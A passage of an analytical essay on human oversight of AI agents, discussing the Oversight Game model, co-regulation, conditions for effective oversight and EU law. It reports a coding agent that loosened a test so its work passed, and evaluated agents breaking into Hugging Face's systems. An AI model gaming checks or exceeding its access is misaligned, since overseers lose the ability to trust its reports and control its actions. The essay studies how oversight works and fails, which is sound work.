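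Overman and Bayati's own model has this feature. Their shared reward subtracts penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing, as the example does. They prove that if some pair of policies is completely safe, the safe pair with the smallest penalties for asking and overseeing is stable, but only against changes that keep it safe. They also prove that with a large enough penalty for unsafe actions, every pair with the highest possible reward is safe, provided that every unsafe pair has at least some minimum chance of causing a violation. Both results are consistent with the example, where ask-and-oversee is the safe pair and has the highest payoff, but neither rules out getting stuck at play-and-trust. Raising the harm to 500 wouldn't rule it out either, because switching to asking alone would still lower the payoff, from −500 to −501.

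Their learning method has the same weakness. Each party separately adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward, and the two are guaranteed to approach some Nash equilibrium, but it needn't be the best one. A large penalty does help by lowering the rates at which checking becomes worthwhile. With a harm of 500, overseeing 0.2% of the time would be enough to make asking worthwhile.

### The experiments

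Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a simulated 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal, then put lava in three places on its usual route. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so a check replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. At first, each party intervened on about half the steps. Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end the AI asked and the human oversaw on 28.2% of steps.

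In a variation, the AI alone paid for asking (0.05) and the human alone paid for overseeing (0.5). Violations again fell to zero, with the AI asking on about 40% of steps and the human overseeing on about 32%. Overman and Bayati cite this as support for a weaker version of their theorem, which limits how much the human can lose when payoffs differ slightly:

greatest loss = 4 × private difference / (1 − discount factor).

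The discount factor is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With the grid's discount factor of 0.99 and their private difference of 0.5, the limit is 200, four times the penalty for entering lava. The guarantee therefore explains little of the good result.

The larger experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a series of about ten steps, usually including two risky ones, and judged how severe the risks were. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when their access should end. Two copies of a language model with 30.5 billion parameters learned to play the roles, one as the AI and the other as the human. They trained on 114 scenarios and were tested on the other 30.

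Across ten runs, the AI asked at over 99% of risky steps and the "human" oversaw at a similar rate. At safe steps, the AI asked 3.9% of the time on average and the "human" oversaw 2.7% of the time, although in one run the AI asked at 19.3% of safe steps. The average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. Overman and Bayati describe the ten runs as successful, so there may also have been unsuccessful runs.

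For the smart lock, they estimate a reward of about 21 for checking only the risky steps, −18 for checking everything and −32 for checking nothing. The first figure looks too high. Asking and overseeing each reduce the reward by 3, so two checks reduce it by 12, not the 6 they subtract, and the task ends early 30% of the time. From their figures, I calculate a reward of between 10.5 and 12.6, which is still by far the highest of the three.

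These results show that two language models can learn to check selectively, but not that they would escape play-and-trust. When the smart-lock assistant chooses how long access should last, the expected penalty is 0.75 × 40 = 30. Counting only this penalty and the costs of 3, each party gains by intervening if the other does so more than 10% of the time. Both models started at about 85% on risky steps, partly because their prompts told them to ask or oversee when an action seemed risky. A harder test would start both near zero. During training, the models chose at random 10% of the time. If half of those choices were to ask or oversee, each would intervene about 5% of the time, too rarely for the other to gain by intervening.

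The experiments also had no human participants, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. Unlike a human overseer, a language model in that role doesn't get bored or have other work to do.

### Does the game fit an engineer and her agent?

An engineer can usually interrupt a coding agent, but the human in the game can't override an AI that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and to isolate the AI's reasons for deferring. If overseeing worked whether or not the AI asked, play-and-oversee would have a payoff of −2 in the example. Play-and-trust would no longer be stable, because the human could raise the payoff from −5 to −2 by switching to oversee on her own.

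However, she would have to oversee every action. If only one action in ten carries the expected harm of 5 and the rest carry none, overseeing all ten lowers her payoff by 20 to prevent a harm of 5. She needs the AI's requests to show her where to look. In the game she can't use them this way, because both parties choose simultaneously. With a real approval prompt, she sees the request before deciding. If she always oversees when asked, the AI's payoff is −3 for asking and −5 for playing, so it asks.

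This solution depends on her actually checking. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, asking in the example would prevent a harm of 0.68 at a cost of 1. The lay summary of *The Oversight Game* describes the same problem, that people stop giving useful responses if an AI asks too often. But in the model itself, neither the cost of a question nor the quality of the human's checks changes with the number of earlier questions. The summary also claims a proof that an AI seeking independence "cannot benefit itself at the expense of the human", without mentioning the proof's conditions.

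Designers must also know the expected harm, because checking in the example is worthwhile only if that harm exceeds 3. If the true figure is 5 and the designers enter 2, the best policy by their figure is never to check, and successful training would produce that policy. The shared reward also requires them to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. If the developers of the coding agent had listed loosening a test as unsafe, they could have blocked it instead. The game is more useful where designers can recognise a risky kind of situation without knowing the right action, as with the smart lock.

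Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that as an AI system makes fewer errors, it costs more to motivate people to stay vigilant. In the example, if a better model halves the expected harm to 2.5, overseeing is worthwhile only if the AI asks more than 80% of the time, and checking is not worthwhile even when both parties cooperate. A firm is then right to relax its oversight, as long as its estimate of the harm is correct and includes rare disasters.

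Giving both parties the same payoff also hides the possibility that the person who checks is not the one harmed. If the engineer bears only 1 of the 5 units of harm, she has no personal reason to spend 2 preventing it, even if the agent always asks. Wharton warns that requiring a human in the loop without changing pay and accountability can create "the illusion of control without the reality".

Finally, the AI must respond to the incentives that the designers assumed. Overman and Bayati can ensure this in an experiment by training the part of the system that decides whether to ask. An engineer who buys a finished agent can't see what its training rewarded. If the training rewarded finishing tasks without interruption, the agent values acting without asking more than the designers assumed, and the theorem protects her only if the real payoffs still meet its conditions. Overman and Bayati present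 the game as a model of cooperative agents, not of agents that try to evade control. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI*, they have a separate framework in which a pool of human or AI supervisors checks systems that a user didn't build and doesn't fully trust.

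## Can co-regulation serve as oversight?

Co-regulation can help an operator work well with an AI system, but the case for using it as oversight is weak. Oversight needs somebody who can tell when the work has become unacceptable and stop it, even when the operator and the system are working together smoothly. The engineer and her coding agent were adjusting to each other well when the loosened test went through, which is partly why she didn't stop it.

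### The argument for replacing supervisory control

The strongest argument for co-regulation starts from a weakness in supervisory control. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that AI agents break the general assumption in automation design that a supervisor who relies on a machine too much can recover her judgement if designers choose a suitable level of automation and help her trust it to the right degree. An agent can complete many steps before the supervisor recovers control, and meanwhile it changes how she thinks about the task. If an engineer has learned from the agent what a normal edit looks like, she will still judge its edits by that standard when told to supervise more carefully.

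Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Gutoreva and colleagues also draw on a theory by Chiriatti and colleagues that adds a System 0, in which AI selects and arranges what a person will think about before they start thinking. By the time the engineer sees a three-line edit and a message that all tests pass, the agent has already influenced what she will consider, and an approval button comes too late to change that. Gutoreva and colleagues conclude that designers must build safety into the human-AI pair, because constraining the AI from outside cannot achieve it.

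It is plausible that working with an agent alters an engineer's judgement, but it doesn't follow that co-regulation should replace supervision. If her judgement has been altered, it is a poor check on the agent, and the pair has no other human judgement to draw on. A reviewer who has never worked with the agent seems a more obvious remedy than a closer relationship with it. Mitchell and colleagues start from nearly the same premise, that extended use of AI erodes the abilities oversight requires, but they want to repair supervision rather than replace it. They argue that developers should give the needs of overseers at least as much weight as the capabilities of agents.

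In Gutoreva and colleagues' taxonomy, cognitive co-regulation means that "neither party fully controls the epistemic outcome" (roughly, what the pair comes to believe). This describes the engineer and her agent well, but an overseer needs the final say on whether the work goes ahead. Gutoreva and colleagues don't want to take that away from her. They want AI systems to justify their claims and signal uncertainty, and they include oversight mechanisms in their description of co-regulation. On this reading, oversight is part of co-regulation, but somebody still has to work out how that oversight operates. Gutoreva and colleagues promise design principles for engineers and governance bodies in their abstract, but they don't list them in the paper.

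Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has "not been directly validated" and that its main concepts still lack measures. They also warn that claims they developed for conversational systems may not apply to agents that work over long periods. This admission damages their argument against supervisory control, because that argument depends on such agents.

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, offer a different reason to see oversight as mutual. They write that it "functions in both directions" because what people click on, share and ask for influences how AI systems learn. They mean that people should examine their own demands and restrain the harmful ones, not that the AI should oversee the human. This fits the coding case. The engineer's requests for fewer questions and shorter edits were reasonable, but they removed occasions when she would have looked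 closely, and an overseer who watched only the agent would have missed this. Xie and Cullen want schools and professional training to teach this self-awareness, but they present no data. People in the moving-dots experiment badly misjudged how much a biased algorithm had influenced them, so self-examination may often fail.

In *Human control of AI systems* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025), Andreas Tsamados, Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo compare supervision with human-machine teaming, using examples mainly from defence and security. They focus on systems built on foundation models, which are hard for a supervisor to predict because they can respond differently to the same input. They conclude that control is better understood as something people and machines produce together than as something a human exercises alone.

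That conclusion is persuasive if control means keeping a system effective as circumstances change, but oversight has a different purpose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, in which human and AI together do better than either alone. Teaming aims at synergy. Suppose the engineer gets 85% of tasks right alone, the agent gets 90%, and together they get 95%. The pair has achieved synergy, but the remaining 5% could be harmless typos or include a fault that destroys customers' data.

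### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a more demanding test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. She can have each to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The account is conceptual, and they say that linking the conditions to practical measures will need considerable empirical research. The conditions are still useful here because mutual adjustment affects each one differently.

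**Causal power** is the overseer's ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot might need a stop button, while the overseer of software that ranks university applicants might only need to be able to disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work.

Mutual adjustment adds to the engineer's causal power but can't secure it alone. An agent that responds to complaints gives her finer control than a stop button does, because she can change how it works without losing the work. But this control lasts only while the agent responds to her, and she may need it most when the agent has stopped responding. Her firm therefore has to provide a permission setting or an off switch that works however the agent behaves. Mutual adjustment can also weaken her causal power if she comes to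 trust the agent and lets it run without approval.

**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and act on it. Mutual adjustment helps with familiar faults, but it can make unfamiliar ones harder to recognise. After a week, the engineer knows that her agent tends to write long edits, and she would notice one sooner than a newcomer. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as gathering cues, which must be available to the overseer and which she must notice and interpret correctly. The engineer's requests left her with fewer cues, her skimming made her less likely to notice them, and forty good edits made her more likely to interpret the forty-first as routine.

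The operator also usually sees the agent's answer before forming her own. Sterz and colleagues warn of anchoring, in which a first piece of information biases later judgement towards it. For example, a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending becomes more alert to facts that support the prediction.

Gutoreva and colleagues cite a distinction between relying on AI the wrong amount and relying on it on the wrong occasions. Suppose 10 of the agent's 100 edits are faulty and the engineer has time to check 10. Experience may have taught her that 10 is the right number to check, but if she picks them at random, she will check only one faulty edit on average. To do better, she needs signs of which edits are suspicious, and she will find fewer of them once the agent has learned to make all its edits look tidy.

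Operators can also fail to notice that a system has changed. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI system's help. The researchers reduced the system's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. At 0% reliability, every correct answer from a physician contradicted the system. Many must therefore have been rejecting its answers one by one without concluding that the system was failing. Operators like these adjust to the system and may still perform tolerably well, but they won't tell anyone that it should be switched off.

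Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the system's answer, a remedy that Sterz and colleagues also discuss. In the final stage, they got 52% right, while those who saw the system's answer first got 65% right. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few participants. The task was also artificial, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on this remedy alone.

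**Self-control** is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through. An overseer lacks it if she is exhausted, or so bored that her mind wanders. The case for co-regulation is stronger for this condition than for the others, because people are bad at watching passively for long periods. An engineer who argues with her agent about the design of a program has more reason to pay attention than one who watches a log.

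Mutual adjustment may lead the operator to stop challenging the system. Approval fatigue and skill loss can develop through ordinary use. Sterz and colleagues add "learned carelessness", a term from Parasuraman and Manzey for the habit of not checking that forms when skipping checks has had no bad consequences. Mutual adjustment therefore helps the operator's self-control if it keeps giving the operator something worth doing, but weakens it if the operator and the system mainly learn to interrupt each other less.

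**Fitting intentions** means that the overseer wants to reduce risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Mutual adjustment does not supply this motive and can weaken it through what Sterz and colleagues call role conflict. In their example, an HR manager must invite the best candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting candidates who seem weaker, she can't fully do both. Similarly, the engineer must release a program by Friday and stop her agent's bad edits, but approving edits quickly helps only with the deadline.

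The system may also discourage correction. McClune (2026), in the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that AI systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them, because a model may respond badly to correction and force her to start again. If so, operators would learn to correct such systems less often. Employers can discourage correction too. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report after every override may leave a bad output alone if she doubts that she can explain her decision.

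On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make an overseer morally responsible for the outcome. If working with the agent has weakened the engineer's knowledge and attention, she is less able to stop the loosened test and less responsible for it. But she approved the edit, so she is the obvious person to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organisations. A firm that treated co-regulation as its oversight would be especially likely to scapegoat the engineer, because nobody else would have the job of overseeing the agent.

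### Independence and the evidence from auditors

Sterz and colleagues treat independent thinking as one aid to epistemic access, but it probably deserves more weight. An overseer can be alert, well-meaning and able to stop the system, and still judge its work by a standard she learned from it. Arguably, she then lacks epistemic access because she doesn't understand the risk, but neither she nor her employer could discover this without comparing her judgement with something outside the interaction.

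A second reviewer is useful to the extent that she misses different things. If two reviewers each miss a fraction m of the faults, then

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m),

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's misses are unrelated to the other's and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. Suppose each misses 20%. With r at 0, both miss 4% of faults. With r at 0.5, both miss 12%. With r at 1, both miss 20%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. If the engineer's colleague has spent months with the same agent, r is likely to be higher than if he has never used it, though it's hard to say by how much.

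Studies of human auditors offer an analogy. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories supplying international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before and when the factory, rather than its buyer, paid for the audit. The data cover only reported violations, so some of the factories with good reports may in fact have had better conditions.

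Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a system there that assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made all these changes together, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from separating auditors from plants and how much from repeating the measurements.

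Familiarity has benefits too. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, found that companies' financial reports were worse in the second and third years with an audit firm than in the fourth to eighth, with no evidence that they got worse again after that. New auditors may not yet know where to look. The study measured the tenure of the audit firm, which can replace its individual auditors, so it doesn't directly contradict the factory study.

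The analogy is imperfect. An auditor may go easy on a factory out of friendship or in the hope of future fees, and the engineer has no such reasons with her agent. But she sees the agent's work all day, while an auditor visits a factory only occasionally, so she has far more opportunity to get used to what she sees. If the analogy holds, her firm should value her knowledge of the agent but also bring in a reviewer who rarely deals with it and whose pay doesn't depend on Friday's release.

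### Speed and scale

Mutual adjustment needs contact between the operator and the system, and a person can keep up close contact with only so many agents. If the engineer runs 20 agents for eight hours and each makes one edit a minute, they produce 9,600 edits. If she takes five minutes to read each edit, she can read 96 in those eight hours, or 1%.

An operator who reads a random 1% of the agents' edits may read enough to correct a common fault. If the same fault appears in 300 edits, she has about a 95% chance of reading at least one of them, and she can then tell the agents to stop. If a fault appears only once, her chance of reading it is 1%. Co-regulation is therefore better suited to frequent, minor faults than to rare disasters, which are a large part of the reason for having oversight.

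The engineer might at least be present for the 1%. But when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, no one was interacting with them closely enough for either side to adjust to the other.

Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time human oversight may not be feasible for systems made up of many agents. They suggest that such systems may also need containment, meaning limits that designers set before anyone uses the system. For the coding agents, this could mean running them on a computer with no access to customers' data. Containment can work even when the operator and the agent don't respond to each other.

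Xie and Cullen propose to deal with scale by spreading oversight through society, so that people in many roles can recognise when a system needs scrutiny. This could work for systems that many people encounter, such as those that recommend news or allocate welfare payments. It would be less useful for agents that work out of public view.

### What the law asks of a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and assessing credit, but probably not ordinary coding agents.

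The EU has postponed the requirement. Under an amending law described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys. McClune notes that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027, and complains that nobody has explained exactly how.

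Under Article 14, the overseer must, as appropriate, be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Sterz and colleagues connect understanding and interpreting with epistemic access, and overriding and stopping with causal power and self-control. Co-regulation could improve the engineer's understanding of a system, but she can override or stop it only if her firm and the developer have given her the means. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but this requirement offers weak protection if she can't tell how much the machine has influenced her.

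These requirements allow the operator to be the only overseer. The Act comes closest to requiring independent oversight in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a police list. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Officials and legislators expressed doubts about human review during 2026. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. Such accountability would make it harder for a bank to blame an error on an employee who had clicked "approve", but it doesn't settle who would detect the error.

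In September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026) reports in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wants reviewers of automated decisions to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. The committee's standard would be hard to meet through co-regulation alone, because the system's output continually shapes the operator's view.

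Laws could also distinguish more clearly between degrees of human involvement. *Formalising human-in-the-loop* uses the mathematics of programs that consult an outside source to distinguish trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of a process, and close interaction throughout. It argues that safety and legal status vary greatly between these arrangements, and that UK and EU law has gaps as a result. Co-regulation involves close interaction, which gives the human more chances to intervene but also gives the system more chances to influence her. A law that simply demanded more involvement could therefore make her judgment worse.

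### Relying on relationships between people

Banks argues that the quality of oversight depends on professionals' relationships with one another, with the developers of the systems they use, and with the people their decisions affect. On this account, good judgement depends on relationships, but the AI system need not be the other party.

Banks values these relationships partly because they involve conflict. A colleague might tell the engineer bluntly that loosening the test was a mistake. Banks worries that people who get used to agreeable AI systems will become less willing to hear such criticism.

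Relationships with developers also matter because, according to Banks, oversight by professional users alone has repeatedly failed to prevent bias in decisions made with AI, so somebody must also change how the systems work. The engineer can reject a loosened test, but only the developer can train the next model not to loosen tests. Banks wants developers to study how professionals work and interact, as well as consult individual experts. That would give operators more influence over retraining.

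This theory is attractive, but Banks's essay is an opinion piece and reports no test of whether overseers with stronger professional relationships stop more harmful outputs. Evidence that expertise develops through relationships doesn't settle the question, because a group of experts can share a blind spot. The experiments on cognitive spillover suggest that colleagues can also pick up an AI system's vocabulary from one another. In the factory study, a relationship between people seems to have weakened the checking, which is another reason for caution. Engineers who discuss their work are not in the same position as an auditor and a factory, but they may become reluctant to find fault if they also have to review each other's approvals.

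### Letting operators adjust while others hold the standard

Gaube and colleagues place the operator, the AI system and their job in a task layer, with one or more separate oversight layers around it. By their definition, human oversight is deliberate and "does not arise incidentally", so an organisation must assign people to do it. Co-regulation can arise without anyone intending it, so it isn't oversight in this sense, even when it prevents harm.

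They recommend at least three layers of oversight. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the coding agent.

| Layer | What people do there | A possible version for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Use the AI system to do the work | The engineer and the agent adjust to each other over edits and questions |
| Real-time oversight | Correct or halt individual outputs before they cause harm | A second engineer reviews every edit that changes a test |
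| Systemic oversight | Look for patterns over days or weeks, then retrain the system or change how people work | A quality team plants faults and restricts the agent's permissions if too many get through |
| Compliance oversight | Enforce legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer compares the tests with the customer's contract |

Under this arrangement, the engineer and the agent would settle the length of edits between themselves, while other people decided what counted as an adequate test. If the engineer's standard for tests drifted, those people could correct it.

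Separate roles don't guarantee independent judgment, however. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to work in several layers, such as a radiologist who both uses a diagnostic system and overrides its errors. If the engineer were her own real-time overseer, the loosened test would probably go through again. The outer layers may also depend on what she tells them. If the quality team learned about faults only from the edits she rejected, the agent would appear to be doing very well when she rejected hardly any. To catch this, the team would have to inspect some edits itself.

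The overseers' standards could also drift. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a feedback loop in which people monitor the work, compare the risks with their goals, and decide whether to intervene. The loop does not by itself keep those goals fixed. A compliance officer who sees the same missing tests every month may start to regard them as normal, even if she has never used the agent.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find weaknesses in the arrangements. In the hiring case, for example, two overseers might each have left a problem to the other. But they tested whether the template was feasible and useful for planning oversight, not whether it reduced harm. They define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe,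 so the exercise doesn't show that their layers are effective.

They also point out that attackers could target the oversight arrangements themselves. Delay is a less dramatic problem. A team that reviews the agent's work every two weeks might well prevent a second loosened test, but the effects of the first could reach customers before the team met.
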